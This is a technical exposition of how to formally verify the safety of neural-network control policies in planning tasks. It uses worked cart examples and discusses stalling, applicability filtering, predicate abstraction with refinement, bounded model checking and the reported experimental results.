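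Such a tie can produce a false proof. Raising the cart's output for "go" from 0.5 to 1 makes both outputs 1 at position 3. Under the strict encoding, the cart can reach positions 1 to 4 but has no step out of 3, and from 4 it can only stay or move back, so the verdict is "safe". If the deployed code resolves the tie in favour of "go", the cart can move from 3 to 5.

The verifier can encode the deployed code's exact tie-breaking rule, or it can permit all tied actions by replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to", which is the inequality above with e = 0. Permitting all tied actions is sound for any tie-breaking rule, though it may raise an alarm about a choice the code never makes. Exact ties between trained outputs are probably rare, and nothing in the report indicates that one affected its benchmarks. But rounding can create ties by turning a small difference between two outputs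 into zero.

If retraining raises the cart's output for "go" from 0.5 to 1.5, the policy changes only at position 3, where it now picks "go", but that one change makes it unsafe. If the proof covers a set of permitted actions, the step-wise query about positions 3 and 4 is enough to catch the change. A controller that keeps learning during operation would need this check after every update. For a fixed network, comparing the checksum of the deployed weight file with that of the verified one shows whether anyone has replaced it.

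### Why reaching a goal is different

Suppose the cart should also reach position 3 or beyond. In the model, its usual policy always gets it there within three steps, because each "go" advances it by at least 1 position. If the real motor fails at position 1, the cart takes no further steps. Every step it has taken is in the model, so the safety proof holds and the cart is safe, but it never reaches the goal.

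Adding a step from every state to itself leaves the same states reachable, so the safety verdict cannot change, but the cart can now stay at 0 forever. Removing steps can also prevent the cart from reaching the goal. For example, the permitted actions include "go" at 0, 1 and 2, which would take the cart to position 3 or 4, but they also allow a policy that always picks "back" and never leaves 0.

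A proof that every run of the model reaches the goal carries over to the real system if the real system keeps taking steps until it reaches the goal. Sidrane and colleagues can therefore use over-approximations for goals as well, because their systems have a next state at every time step. They also fix the number of steps in advance, for example by requiring a pendulum's angle to be at least −5 degrees at some point in the first ten steps. Without such a limit, nondeterminism often makes the proof fail. Suppose a cart should return from 4 to 0 by always picking "back", but in the model "back" may leave the cart where it is. The model then includes a run on which the cart never moves, so it can't be used to prove that every run reaches 0.

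## What happens when the policy picks an action that is not available

A policy network's largest output may belong to an action that is impossible in the current state. The run then ends in the model, which Vinzent and Hoffmann call stalling. A policy can count as safe merely because it stalls before it does any harm, even though the real machine might keep moving.

### Four readings of a stalled run

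Suppose that, instead of a reverse gear, the cart has a winch that can pull it back only from position 4 onwards. Both "back" operators now have the guard x ≥ 4, and the rest of the model stays the same. The usual policy still picks "back" at position 3, where that action is no longer available. A search from 0 finds only positions 1 to 4, and the verdict is "safe".

Whether this verdict holds for the real cart depends on what the cart does at position 3 when the winch cannot grip it. If the cart stays there, the restricted system gains only a step from 3 to itself, so the cart is still safe.

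If the cart repeats its last command, the verdict depends on how the cart reached 3. A cart that arrived by "go" drives on to 4 or 5, so the run 0 → 1 → 3 → 5 ends on the broken rails. A cart that the winch pulled from 4 to 3 repeats "back", which still has no effect. To represent this behaviour, the model's state must include the last command.

If the controller takes the next-best action, it picks "go" at 3, because no other action is available there. The cart then moves to 4 or 5, no matter how it reached 3.

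| Behaviour at position 3 | Start at 0 | Start at 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The run ends (the model as written) | safe | safe |
| The cart stays at 3 | safe | safe |
| The cart repeats its last command | unsafe | safe |
| The controller takes the next-best action | unsafe | unsafe |

Taking the next-best action is not always the most dangerous choice. If the cart could brake at every position and the network ranked braking second at position 3, the last row would be safe for both starts.

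The machine's design determines which row applies. Control engineers face a similar question when a computer misses a deadline and no new command arrives. In *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021), the actuator can either hold the previous command or set the command to zero. In the example in *Real-Time scheduling* (2015), a buffer keeps the old command and the actuator uses it again. "Hold" here means repeating the command, so a cart that holds a drive command keeps driving. Setting the command to zero does not always keep a machine in place either, since a drone without thrust falls.

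Many papers rule out stalling by definition. Schmalz and Jain allow a policy to pick only applicable actions. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) does the same and also assumes that every state has at least one applicable action. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of policies for bridge maintenance, assumes that all actions are available in all states. Anyone who relies on such a result has to check that the deployed controller meets the assumption.

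A solver can perform this check with a query about single decisions. For the cart with the winch, positions 0 to 4 form an inductive invariant of the restricted system. The verifier asks whether the policy picks "back" anywhere in this set where the winch cannot grip:

0 ≤ x ≤ 4, h = max(0, x − 2), h > 0.5, x ≤ 3.

The solver returns x = 3. If neither this query nor the one for "go" had a solution, the policy would never stall in a reachable state, and all four rows of the table would agree.

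### Applicability filtering

A common remedy is to let the policy choose only among the applicable actions. Write yₗ(s) for the network's output for action l in state s, and app(s) for the set of applicable actions, meaning those for which at least one operator has a guard that holds in s. Vinzent and Hoffmann define the filtered policy as follows:

- If app(s) is not empty, π(s) is the action l in app(s) with the largest yₗ(s).
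- If app(s) is empty, π(s) is a special label τ that has no operators.

With unavailable actions filtered out, runs can end only in states where no action is possible. Filtering also makes training easier, because the network no longer has to learn which actions are possible in each state. Unlike a shield, it does not remove actions for being dangerous.

The filter changes the policy's choice only in states where the unfiltered policy would stall. The filtered restricted system therefore keeps every step of the unfiltered one and may add some. If the filtered system is safe, so is the unfiltered one, but the cart with the winch shows that the reverse does not always hold, so a safety proof without the filter does not show that a controller with the filter is safe. Filtering is off by default in Vinzent's *PPAToolset* software, so a user whose controller filters its actions has to switch it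 on.

The deployed filter must also agree with the guards in the model. If its code wrongly treats the winch as usable at position 3, the controller still picks "back" there and the cart stalls, even though it never stalls in the verified model.

### The extra cost for the solver

Without filtering, "π picks l" means yₗ > yₗ′ for every other action l′. With filtering, each comparison gets an alternative:

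yₗ > yₗ′, or l′ is not applicable in s.

The solver query already contains the guard of an operator for l, so l itself needs no further condition. For the cart with the winch, the query whether "go" can lead out of positions 0 to 4 in a two-position move becomes

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions in a state where 0 ≤ x ≤ 4. The first action is always available, has a score of 0.5, and adds 2 to x, so x′ = x + 2. The second is available only when x > 3 and has a score of h = max(0, x − 2). If the policy takes the highest-scoring available action, it takes the first when (0.5 > h or x ≤ 3). That action can reach an unsafe state, defined by x′ ≥ 5, only from x = 3, where the second action has the higher score but is unavailable.

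The solution is x = 3 and x′ = 5. The cart can reach 3 from 1 or 2, so this is a real unsafe run. Without "or x ≤ 3", the query has no solution.

On larger models, the alternatives take a lot of computation to check. An action l′ is inapplicable if the guards of all its operators fail, and a guard fails if any one of its conditions fails. Marabou, the solver that Vinzent and Hoffmann use, accepts a disjunction only as a list of alternatives, each a conjunction of linear constraints. A direct translation therefore needs one alternative for each way of picking one failing condition per operator. With k operators of m conditions each, there are mᵏ alternatives, so ten operators with three conditions each produce 59,049. The solver may have to split on these as well as on the ReLUs.

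The most effective of Vinzent and Hoffmann's four enhancements replaces the long disjunction with a short one for each operator of l′. Each short disjunction requires that yₗ > yₗ′ or that at least one condition in that operator's guard fails. The meaning is unchanged, because the short disjunctions all hold if yₗ > yₗ′, and otherwise they all hold only if every guard fails. The ten operators now need ten disjunctions with four alternatives each.

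The second enhancement removes duplicate auxiliary variables. Marabou rewrites each general linear constraint inside a disjunction as an equation with an auxiliary variable and a bound on that variable. The comparison yₗ > yₗ′ now occurs once per operator, so the encoding uses one auxiliary variable for all its copies.

The other two enhancements use what is already known about the states in a query. In the abstraction algorithm that uses the filter, each query concerns a group of states, and the algorithm has already tested which operators can apply somewhere in the group. If an operator can't apply anywhere in the group, its guard always fails and the solver can drop its disjunction. The fourth enhancement computes the smallest and largest values that a linear expression can take within the known variable bounds. A constraint that always holds or never holds within these bounds can be simplified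 away.

For the cart with the winch, "back" is never applicable at positions 0 to 3, so the policy must pick "go" and a query about those positions doesn't need to compare outputs. At positions 4 and 5, both actions are always applicable, so a query needs only the comparison between outputs.

### Experiments with and without the filter

Vinzent and Hoffmann tested the enhancements on nondeterministic versions of three planning problems: Blocksworld with four, six or eight blocks, the 8-puzzle, and Transport. The networks came from the earlier work by Vinzent and colleagues and had two hidden layers with 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. For Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle, some policies took move costs into account and others ignored them. This gave 27 verification tasks, each limited to 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory.

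With the filter but no enhancements, the verifier settled 7 tasks. Adding only the short disjunctions raised this to 17, and adding all four enhancements raised it to 18. Without the filter, the verifier settled 19. The table gives some of the running times in seconds.

| Task (neurons per layer) | Filter, no enhancements | Filter, all enhancements | No filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 blocks, cost-aware (16) | 41,459 | 40 | 27 |
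| 4 blocks, cost-ignoring (64) | 29,202 | 214 | 14 |
| 6 blocks, cost-ignoring (32) | over the limit | 7,620 | 68 |
| 8-puzzle, cost-ignoring (32) | over the limit | 12,263 | 15,789 |
| Transport (64) | 42 | 1 | 0.4 |

The speed-up on the first task is about a thousandfold, which matches the "up to three orders of magnitude" that Vinzent and Hoffmann report. Their description of the filtered method as close in performance to the unfiltered one is fair for the smallest tasks, but with six blocks and 32 neurons the filter still makes verification more than a hundred times slower.

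On the 8-puzzle task in the table, the policy with 32 neurons per layer was safe without the filter and unsafe with it, so its proof of safety had depended on stalling. With the filter, runs also stopped at goal states, but stopping earlier can only remove unsafe runs, so the filter must have caused the change.

This example gives little evidence of how often stalling hides a danger in a good policy. The 8-puzzle policies never reach the goal, according to Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, who therefore left that benchmark out of their experiments in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. On Blocksworld and Transport, the filter changed no verdict. The networks had also learned without a filter, so the experiment shows what can happen when engineers add one after training. Training with the filter might produce different policies.

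Jain, Cascioli and colleagues apply the same filter to policies made of decision trees. They add a penalty to the score of every inapplicable action, large enough that the action can never score better than an applicable one. They then use a solver for tree ensembles on the resulting problem.

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues also include filtering in their definition of a policy in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (2026). They replace ordinary neural networks with networks of logical formulas, partly because ordinary ones are still so hard to verify. With a limit of 24 hours per task, they could determine whether the ordinary networks were safe on only five of 26 benchmarks.

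### Runs that end at the goal

A run may also end because the policy has finished its task. Suppose the original cart, without the winch, should reach position 3 or beyond, and its policy picks "go" wherever it can. A single move from 0, 1 or 2 takes the cart no further than 4, so if it stops as soon as it reaches the goal, it never touches the broken rails. An ordinary safety check still reports the run 0 → 1 → 3 → 5, even though the cart would stop at 3.

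A reach-avoid property (φ₀, φ_U, G), where G describes the goal states, excludes such runs. Vinzent and Hoffmann call a policy unsafe if the restricted system has a path s₀, …, sₙ such that s₀ meets φ₀, sₙ meets φ_U, and no state on the path meets G. To check this with the existing algorithm, they add "not G" to the unsafe condition and to the guard of every operator, so goal states have no outgoing steps.

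This also fits how the benchmark policies learned. Their training episodes stopped at the goal, so they had no experience of what to do afterwards. In the experiments, however, the change did not affect any verdict, because every policy that was safe up to the goal was also safe beyond it.

The definition has a gap when a state is both a goal and unsafe. Suppose the cart's goal is now position 4 or beyond. The run 0 → 1 → 3 → 5 ends on the broken rails, but position 5 is in G, so the path does not count and the policy is safe under the definition. Both Jain, Cascioli and colleagues and Putrich and colleagues require only the states before sₙ to lie outside G, which makes this policy unsafe. Their version is better for a real machine. Encoding it only requires adding "not G" to the guards and leaving the unsafe condition unchanged.

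Stopping at the goal is an assumption about the machine, just like stopping after a stall. Schmalz and Jain make this assumption explicit by giving each goal state a step back to itself. If the cart can coast from 3 to 5 after its motor switches off, the model must include that step. If the machine begins its next job where the last one ended, the start condition must also include those end states.

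Putrich and colleagues point out that a reach-avoid property in this form does not require the policy to reach the goal, despite its name. In their simulations of one transport benchmark, the neural policy reached the goal in 0 per cent of runs and a failure state in fewer than 1 per cent.

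## Computing the proof: abstraction and refinement

The verifier must search the policy-restricted system for a path to an unsafe state. Explicit enumeration visits the reachable states one at a time. Bounded model checking uses a solver to look for an unsafe path of a given length. Policy predicate abstraction groups the states and searches the groups rather than individual states.

### Explicit enumeration

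The search through the cart's table was an explicit enumeration. On larger models, a program does the same. It runs the network on each state it finds and stores the state to avoid expanding it again. If the search finishes, it proves whether the policy is safe for runs of every length.

The program only runs the network instead of analyzing it, so the size of the network hardly matters. Bak and Tran had the same advantage with ACAS Xu because they rounded the states to a grid, which let them evaluate the networks on single inputs.

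Memory is the main limit on enumerating states. In Vinzent and colleagues' version of Blocksworld, a hand moves blocks between stacks, any move can fail, and each failure adds 1 to a cost counter for that block. Two states with the same stacks but different counters are different states, so every extra block multiplies the number of states. If a state takes 40 bytes, 4 gigabytes hold about 100 million states. Enumeration stayed within that limit only on Racetrack.

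### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking describes a whole run in one solver query. For a run of L steps, the query asks for states s₀, …, s_L such that

s₀ meets φ₀, every (sᵢ, π(sᵢ), sᵢ₊₁) is in T, and s_L meets φ_U.

The verifier starts with a small L and raises it one step at a time. A solution is a concrete unsafe run. If there is no solution for any length up to L, the policy is safe for L steps but may be unsafe later. In principle, a large enough L would determine whether the policy is safe for runs of any length, because the shortest route to a state never repeats a state. Six steps are therefore enough for the cart's seven positions, but a model with 282 million states would require a bound of almost 282 million by the same argument.

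In practice, only very small bounds are feasible because the query contains one copy of the network for each step. In the 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues gave a simple implementation 12 hours per task. For networks with two hidden layers of 16 neurons, it completed 12 steps on Racetrack and 6 on Blocksworld with six blocks. With 64 neurons per layer, it completed 7 and 4 steps, respectively, and on the 8-puzzle it could not complete a single step.

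It did find short unsafe runs. On Racetrack, it found a three-step run in 37 seconds for the smallest network. On a transport problem, it found a one-step run in 57 seconds with 16 neurons per layer and in almost six hours with 32, but found nothing in 12 hours with 64.

### Grouping states

Policy predicate abstraction can prove safety for runs of any length without listing the states. It uses a set of predicates, which are linear constraints on the state variables, such as x ≥ 5 or x ≤ y. Two states belong to the same abstract state if every predicate has the same truth value in both. With k predicates there can be up to 2ᵏ abstract states, though many combinations of truth values are impossible. For example, no state satisfies x ≥ 5 but not x ≥ 3.

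The abstraction is a transition system whose states are the groups. It has a step from group A to group B with label l if the restricted system has at least one such step from a state in A to a state in B. To find out, the verifier runs the abstract transition test for each operator (g, l, u):

Is there a state s in A such that g holds in s, u turns s into a state in B, and π(s) = l?

A witness is a state that satisfies all three conditions. The test concerns a single decision, so its query contains one copy of the network, however long the runs are. This method solves many such queries instead of the few very large ones used in bounded model checking.

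The method is sound because the abstraction is an over-approximation. If the restricted system has a step from s to s′, the abstraction has a step from the group of s to the group of s′, with s as the witness. Every path of the restricted system therefore has a counterpart in the abstraction. A group is a start group if it contains a start state, and unsafe if it contains an unsafe state. If no path leads from a start group to an unsafe group, no run of the policy reaches an unsafe state.

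An unsafe path in the abstraction does not by itself prove that the policy is unsafe. The path may enter a group of states at one state and leave it from another, which no real run can do.

### Answering the transition test

Each group may have many possible successors. The verifier builds them one predicate at a time and uses implications between predicates to shorten the search. For instance, if x ≥ 5 is true in the successor, x ≥ 3 must also be true.

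For each candidate, the verifier first leaves out the network and checks whether the guard and the update alone can be satisfied. This query takes little compute, and if it has no solution, neither does the full query. If it does have a solution, the verifier must add the network and solve the full query. A general-purpose SMT solver such as Z3 can do this but is very slow with ReLU networks.

Marabou is much faster on networks, but it treats their inputs as real numbers, whereas the state variables are integers. The verifier therefore relaxes the query, letting the variables take any real value within their bounds. Every integer solution is also a real one, so if the relaxed query has no solution, the abstraction does not contain the step being checked. If the relaxed query has a solution, its values may not be integers.

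Suppose the output for "go" is fixed at 0.3 and the output for "back" is ReLU(x − 2.5) + ReLU(2.5 − x), which is the distance between x and 2.5. This network picks "go" only between 2.2 and 2.8, a range that contains none of the cart's positions. If the verifier checks whether the policy picks "go" anywhere from 0 to 4, Marabou might return x = 2.5.

Branch and bound handles such answers by picking a variable with a fractional value and splitting the query in two, one for the integers below that value and one for those above. Here one query adds the condition x ≤ 2 and the other adds x ≥ 3. In both ranges the output for "back" is at least 0.5, so neither query has a solution, and the policy never picks "go". If either query had returned another fraction, the verifier would have split it again. The process ends because each variable has only finitely many integer values.

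The verifier may also use the relaxed answer and keep the step. This is sound because an extra step can cause a false alarm but never a false proof. For the same reason, the verifier must keep any step whose query times out.

Vinzent and colleagues compared these options. With Z3 alone, the verifier completed the abstraction for only a few combinations of task and predicates. Running Marabou first helped, and so did passing its bounds on the nodes to Z3, which fixed some of the ReLU cases in advance. The best exact variant used branch and bound, never sent the network to Z3, and was only slightly slower than accepting the relaxed answers.

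### Two kinds of false alarm

The 2022 method required someone to choose the predicates by hand. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). The verifier builds the abstraction and looks for an unsafe path. If it finds none, the policy is safe. Otherwise, it checks whether the path corresponds to a real run, which would prove the policy unsafe. If no real run corresponds to the path, the counterexample is spurious, and the verifier adds predicates and repeats the process.

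In ordinary predicate abstraction, a counterexample is spurious when its next step is impossible from the state the run has reached, although it is possible from another state in the same group. With a neural policy, a counterexample can also be spurious because the step is possible from the reached state but the policy picks another action there.

The check first leaves out the network. It takes the start group and operator sequence from the abstract path and uses Z3 to test, one operator at a time, whether a start state in that group can follow the sequence to an unsafe state. If the test fails at any step, the alarm is of the first kind, and the constraint that failed, either a guard or the unsafe condition, becomes a new predicate.

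The algorithm also adds the constraint's weakest preconditions as predicates. These are the conditions that must hold earlier on the path for the constraint to hold at that point. The algorithm computes them by substitution. For example, if the constraint is x ≥ 5 after an update that sets x to x + 2, the weakest precondition is x + 2 ≥ 5, or x ≥ 3. These predicates let the abstraction track the constraint along the whole path.

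If a concrete path exists, the algorithm runs the network on its states. If the network picks the required action in each of them, the path is a real unsafe run. Otherwise the alarm is of the second kind, and the algorithm takes the first state s where the network picks a different action. The transition test has already supplied a witness w, where the network does pick the required action.

Ideally, the new predicates would trace the boundary between states where the network selects the action and states where it doesn't. That boundary can be very complicated, so the algorithm uses witness splitting, which only separates s from w. For each variable v in which they differ, it adds v > w(v) if s has the larger value and v < w(v) if s has the smaller one, together with the weakest preconditions. A cruder alternative, concretization exclusion, separates s from all other states by adding v ≤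 s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1 for every variable.

### A worked proof

Another cart again has positions 0 to 6, and 5 and 6 are unsafe, but its moves are different and it may start at 0 or 4. "Go" adds 2 to the position and is available up to position 4. "Back" subtracts 2, except that at 0 and 1 it takes the cart to 0. The policy picks "go" only at 0 and 3.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
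| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy picks | go | back | back | go | back | back | back |
| Next position | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The table shows that the cart visits only 0, 2 and 4, so the policy is safe. The abstraction has to establish this without the table.

With no predicates at all, every position is in one group, which is both a start group and unsafe. No start state is itself unsafe, so this is a false alarm, and the refinement adds the unsafe condition x ≥ 5 as the first predicate. The groups are now {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6}. To see whether "go" leads from the first to the second, the transition test asks for a solution of

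0 ≤ x ≤ 4, x′ = x + 2, x′ ≥ 5, π(x) = go.

The witness is x = 3, so the abstraction has a one-step unsafe path. The algorithm finds a matching concrete path from start state 4 to state 6. But the network selects "back" at 4, so the alarm is of the second kind. State 4 has a larger value than the witness, so witness splitting adds the predicate x > 3.

This gives the groups {0, 1, 2, 3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The policy takes the cart from 4 to 2, which is harmless. But position 3 still shares a group with start state 0, so the abstraction again has a step from a start group to {5, 6}. This time no concrete path matches, because 0 is the only start state in the group and "go" takes it to 2, so the alarm is of the first kind. The constraint x ≥ 5 fails after the step, and its weakest precondition adds x ≥ 3.

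The four groups are now {0, 1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The policy keeps the cart within {0, 1, 2} once it is there, and moves it there from 4. Position 3 is not a start state, and no step from {0, 1, 2} or {4} leads to it. The search therefore reaches only {0, 1, 2} and {4}, so the policy is safe.

The proof did not require separating positions 0, 1 and 2 from one another. It also produces an inductive invariant, the set of positions 0, 1, 2 and 4, which a second tool can check without repeating the refinement.

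### Why refinement ends

Vinzent and colleagues prove that refinement is complete, meaning that it reaches a correct verdict after finitely many rounds from any initial set of predicates. Each refinement splits at least one group into two non-empty parts. A system with N states has at most N non-empty groups, so there can be at most N − 1 refinements.

In the example, the split was easy to see because 3 and 4 shared a group until x > 3 separated them. On a longer abstract path, each step has its own witness, and the step from one witness only has to end in the same group as the next witness. If the new predicates separate any of these end states from the next witness, they have split a group. Otherwise, the truth value of the new constraint at the last witness carries back through the weakest preconditions to the first witness. The precondition reached there has the opposite value at the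 start state of the concrete path, which was in the same group as the first witness, so the new predicates separate those two states.

The theorem holds even though the check for a real unsafe run is incomplete. The algorithm tests the network on only one concrete path per round, and another path with the same operators might be a real unsafe run. Ruling that out immediately would take a query with one copy of the network for each step, as in bounded model checking. Instead, the algorithm splits off the misleading states in later rounds until it finds the real run. On one transport task, 20 of 22 rounds dealt with alarms of the second kind, presumably because the algorithm was searching for the right start state.

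The method is complete but can be slow. In the worst case, refinement continues until every state has its own group, so the verifier enumerates them all and also makes solver queries at each step.

### Why fixing the policy can save work

In their 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues found that analysing the full system was often no easier than analysing the system restricted to the policy's actions, even though the queries for the full system contain no network. The experiments covered Racetrack, Blocksworld with six and eight blocks, SlidingTiles (the 8-puzzle) and Transport, where a truck carries packages over a bridge.

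A technical report by Vinzent and colleagues gives the safety conditions. In Blocksworld, the blocks must not all be on the table at once. In the 8-puzzle, a randomly chosen tile must never occupy a randomly chosen position. In Transport, a truck has 15 packages to deliver but must not cross the bridge with more than one on board. For each task, networks of three sizes were trained with deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method. Vinzent and Hoffmann later reused these networks under the same limits of 12 hours and 4 gigabytes.

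The experiments used predicates of the form v ≥ c, adding them gradually until they distinguished every value of every variable. The version that ignored the policy was faster with few predicates, but the version that included it was usually faster with many, because it reached far fewer groups. In the last round of the worked example, the policy similarly reaches two of the four groups. Without the policy, "go" also leads from 1 to 3, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 6, so the search has to deal with all four.

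Small groups also make the network queries easier, because a narrow range of inputs leaves fewer ReLUs undecided. Running time was therefore lowest for medium-sized predicate sets, since coarser sets led to hard queries and finer ones to too many groups. On the two Blocksworld tasks, the best sets contained 40 and 56 per cent of all predicates. They included every predicate about the blocks and none about the cost counters. Vinzent and colleagues caution that the saving depends on the small size of their networks. The saving is also irrelevant when the full system is unsafe, as it usually is, because then only the restricted system can be proved safe.

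In Blocksworld, the abstraction proved every start group safe once all the predicates about blocks were included. In SlidingTiles, it proved 4,839 of 4,900 start groups safe, many of them with smaller predicate sets. In Racetrack, it proved nothing until the predicates distinguished every state, by which point nothing was being abstracted away.

### Experiments with automatic refinement

For the 2023 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues kept the networks and limits, dropped Racetrack, and added Blocksworld with four blocks. They started each of the 27 tasks with no predicates. With witness splitting, the verifier proved 14 policies safe and 6 unsafe, and left 7 undecided. These policies chose among all actions, without applicability filtering.

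The table gives running times in seconds for the Blocksworld policies that ignore move costs. Every policy in the table that the verifier finished checking is safe.

| Blocks | 16 neurons per layer | 32 neurons per layer | 64 neurons per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 82 |
| 6 | 255 | 281 | 5,934 |
| 8 | 29,156 | over the limit | over the limit |

Adding two blocks multiplied the running time by 20 to over 100. Doubling the layer width from 16 to 32 neurons added little time on the smaller tasks, but going from 32 to 64 neurons multiplied the time by 6 with four blocks and by 21 with six. (For some of the same tasks, the unfiltered running times that Vinzent and Hoffmann reported in 2024 are several times shorter.) On the 8-puzzle, the two safety proofs took more than 11 of the 12 hours and needed 123 and 128 predicates, while most other successful runs ended with fewer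 than 70.

The verifier can stop building an abstraction as soon as it finds an unsafe path, so it first explores the groups that look closest to an unsafe one. It measures closeness by counting the predicates whose truth values differ from those that the unsafe condition implies. This heuristic increased the number of tasks the verifier settled from 13 to 20.

Concretization exclusion settled 17 tasks. It was often faster than witness splitting on the easier ones, and on one task with six blocks it took 19 minutes, compared with 99 for witness splitting. On another task, it took more than seven hours, while witness splitting took 40 minutes.

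Vinzent and colleagues also translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general model checker, and ran six of its methods. Five of these can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. nuXmv treats the network as a very large guard, and its methods are not designed for guards with a separate case distinction for every neuron.

The comparison is closer on unsafe policies. nuXmv was faster on three of the six. On Blocksworld with eight blocks, for instance, it took 8 seconds and witness splitting took 169. On the other three, all from Transport, witness splitting was between about 11 and 190 times faster than the best nuXmv method. All six unsafe runs had at most four steps, which suits bounded model checking, so the results give little evidence about unsafe runs that take dozens of steps.

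Running times also vary considerably between runs. In *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification*, Vinzent, Wu and colleagues tried to improve the splitting with ideas such as splitting only on the variables that the network's decision depends on near the witness, or placing the split halfway between the two states. They ran seven variants with ten random seeds each, and none was clearly best. Even random splits came within the same order of magnitude as the best variant on more than half of the tasks. For every variant, the spread between runs was often about as large as the average.

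A policy with eight blocks and 32 neurons per layer, which the earlier experiments had left undecided, turned out to be safe. The average running time implies that ordinary witness splitting proved it safe in only one run out of ten. One successful run is enough for a valid proof, so it makes sense to run several seeds in parallel.

### Larger networks and other kinds of policy

The largest neural policies whose size is given in these experiments have two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 128 ReLUs. The verifier proved some of them safe, but failed on both with eight blocks. More recent results do not suggest that this limit has moved far. In the 2026 experiments by Putrich and colleagues, 17 of the 26 benchmarks have at least 10¹⁵ states. The verifier settled five of these 17, finding four safe and one unsafe. The paper does not give the sizes of the neural networks.

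The verifier reached a verdict on up to 16 benchmarks with the formula networks, which have one layer of 128 to 512 nodes and learned by imitating the neural policies. One safety proof took 43 seconds, while verifying the neural policy for the same task took more than six hours. The comparison somewhat favours the formula networks, because Putrich and colleagues trained several for each task and picked those with the best verdicts. The group of formula networks with the most verdicts also reached the goal less often, in 57 per cent of simulated runs on average, compared with 83 per cent for the neural networks.

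The abstraction does not depend on how the policy is represented, so any solver that answers the transition test correctly can be used. In 2024, Jain and colleagues replaced Marabou with Veritas, a solver for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. Veritas accepts only bounds on single variables, so they encoded other linear constraints as additional trees that lower the tested action's score wherever a constraint fails. For integer variables, this requires one tree for every combination of values that violates the constraint, which is practical only if each constraint involves few variables.

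The tree policies were trained to imitate neural ones and performed about as well, and verifying them was typically orders of magnitude faster. nuXmv also worked better on trees than on neural networks, and it solved some tasks that the abstraction did not. These results are probably the strongest argument for trees if a team can still choose the form of its policy, though it must then deploy the trees and not the network they imitate.

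Refinement is harder in the probabilistic version by Vinzent and colleagues, because counterexamples there take a more complicated form than a single path.

### Choosing a procedure

Looking for an unsafe run is worthwhile before attempting a proof. Simulation takes the least computation, but bounded model checking can find short unsafe runs that random simulation would rarely hit.

If the reachable states fit in memory, enumeration is the first choice for a proof because it is exact, works with networks of almost any size, and can run the deployed code. A trial run soon shows whether the number of states levels off. If it keeps growing and the network is small, policy predicate abstraction with refinement is the better option. A user who already knows which variables matter for safety can supply predicates about them from the start.

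If computing the abstraction times out, a narrower start condition or a smaller network may help. On Blocksworld with four blocks and policies that take costs into account, the proof took seven hours with 64 neurons per layer and six minutes with 16. A timeout doesn't suggest that a policy is safe. In experiments by Putrich and colleagues, simulation showed that at least 18 of the 21 neural policies the verifier left undecided were unsafe.

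## Continuous states and random outcomes

Enumeration and predicate abstraction both rely on the model having finitely many states. A pendulum's angle or a car's speed is a real number, so the verifier can't enumerate the states, and refinement may never end. For such systems, the verifier computes with regions of states instead. Some models also include the probability of each outcome of an action. The verifier can then try to prove that an accident is unlikely, which is useful when no policy can rule it out.

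### Splitting the states into cells

Suppose the cart can be anywhere on the track, so its position x is a real number. "Go" moves it forward by 1 to 2 units, "back" moves it back by at most 1 unit, and positions of 5 or more are unsafe. We use the first cart's network, which now picks "go" when x is below 2.5 and "back" when x is above it.

The verifier cuts the track into cells of length 1, each of which includes its lower end but not its upper end. For every cell and every action, it asks a solver whether the network can pick that action anywhere in the cell. For "go" in the cell from 2 to 3, the query is

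2 ≤ x < 3, h = max(0, x − 2), 0.5 ≥ h.

One solution is x = 2. The query for "back" ends with the condition h ≥ 0.5 and has the solution x = 2.7. The verifier therefore permits both actions in this cell.

| Cell | Permitted actions | Next position lies between |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | go | 1 and 3 |
| 1 to 2 | go | 2 and 4 |
| 2 to 3 | go, back | 1 and 5 |
| 3 to 4 | back | 2 and 4 |
| 4 to 5 | back | 3 and 5 |

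A cart that starts in the first cell never leaves these five cells, because the upper ends are excluded. The policy is therefore safe for runs of any length.

The cells over-approximate the policy. In the cell from 2 to 3, the model contains a "go" move from 2.9, although the network picks "back" there. This is harmless here, but a single cell from 2 to 4 would cause a false alarm because it would allow "go" everywhere up to 4, including moves that end just below 6. Splitting that cell at 3 removes the false alarm.

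Solver queries are needed because running the network at many points of a cell can still miss actions that the policy takes elsewhere in the cell. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), a study of aircraft collision avoidance, includes a plot where the region for one advisory looks unbroken. The plot comes from finitely many points, so the study uses a network verifier to determine which advisories are possible there.

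The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Six variables with 20 intervals each give 64 million cells, and each cell needs one query per action.

### Following the reachable region

Instead of cutting up the whole state space, the verifier can start from the region of start states and compute, for each time step, a region that contains every state the system could be in by then. OVERT, the method by Sidrane and colleagues that puts piecewise-linear bounds on nonlinear functions, works this way. One of its test cases is a pendulum with the equations

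θ′ = θ + 0.1 ω

ω′ = ω + 0.2 sin θ + 0.8 u,

where θ is the angle from upright in radians, ω is the angular velocity and u is the torque that the network picks. The pendulum starts with θ between 1 and 1.2 and ω between 0 and 0.2. The angle must not fall below −0.2167 at any of the next 25 steps.

OVERT first breaks the equations into simple pieces. Here it introduces a variable v for sin θ, which leaves v = sin θ as the only nonlinear constraint. If the equations multiplied two variables x and y, it would first shift the variables to make them positive, then rewrite the product as exp(log x + log y).

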